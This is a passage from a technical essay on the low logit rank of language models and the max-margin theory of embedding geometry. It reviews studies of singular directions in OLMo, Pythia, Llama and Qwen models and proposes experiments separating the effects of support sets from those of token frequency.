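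The rank is only approximately low. In OLMo-7b, the i-th largest singular value is proportional to i^(−0.536). If 10,000 singular values followed this rule, the largest 100 would contribute about 62 percent of the sum of squares but only 11 percent of the nuclear norm, the quantity minimized in the max-margin theory.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a language model has exact low rank if and only if it can be written as a simple recurrent model, which updates a small hidden state with a linear map chosen by the current token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence. Low rank here means that a short vector can summarize what matters in a history for predicting any continuation. The max-margin account concerns only the next token and which tokens never follow a context. Evidence for low rank across continuations is therefore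 not evidence for the low rank in the max-margin account, and a low-rank matrix could also encode how often tokens follow a context.

Weilun Xu's *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* comes closer to the theory. It decomposes the output matrices of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, into singular directions. If the growing component that excludes off-support tokens occupies the strongest directions, the weakest ones should distinguish among plausible tokens.

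Xu replaced the part of each context embedding in the weakest 5 percent of directions with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The logits moved less than under the random changes, but the predictions changed several times as much. The effect was mostly on the two most probable tokens. In all ten models, probability moving between those two tokens made up a larger share of the effect, relative to random changes, in the weakest directions than in the strongest.

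The other half of the prediction was not confirmed. If the strongest directions exclude implausible tokens, changing them should mainly move probability between the two leading tokens and all the rest. Only one of the models for which Xu had specified the test in advance, and none of the Pythia models, showed more of this effect in the strongest directions than in the weakest. Word frequency also explains much of the positive result. Pairs of frequent tokens chosen without regard to context differ strongly along the weakest directions, and the two leading tokens differ along them only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much.

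The theory doesn't require such a separation, because its two components can share directions among the word embeddings. The result therefore supports the theory only weakly, and it concerns the output matrix rather than the angles between contexts.

### A comparison that would isolate support

None of these studies separates the effects of support from those of frequency in a large model. The clustering of GPT-2's embeddings doesn't either, since it used no support matrix. Separating them would require a model with public training text and checkpoints, such as OLMo 2.

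Researchers could start with short prefixes that occur thousands of times at the beginning of training sequences, and count the tokens that follow each one. They would ignore tokens below the loss-dependent frequency threshold suggested earlier, so that stray tokens don't dominate. For each prefix, they would look for two other prefixes at the same Fisher–Rao distance from it, one with the same support set and one with a different set. These two should share the same number of words with the original prefix and be about equally common. After subtracting the average embedding, they would compare the angles between the original prefix's embedding and each of the other two across checkpoints.

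Exact matches may be scarce in natural text, and wording is hard to control completely. An experiment could avoid both problems by continuing to train two copies of a model on edited text. For example, "mat" might follow each of two common contexts three quarters of the time, and "sofa" the rest. For one copy, the researchers would reverse these odds after one of the contexts. For the other copy, they would replace every "sofa" after that same context with "mat". Both edits move the context's next-token distribution by the same Fisher–Rao distance without changing the context's wording.

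If the distance between predictions determines the angle, the edited context should move equally far from its partner in both copies. If support determines the angle, the two contexts should separate in both copies. They should then realign in the first copy as the loss on them approaches its bound, but stay apart in the second.
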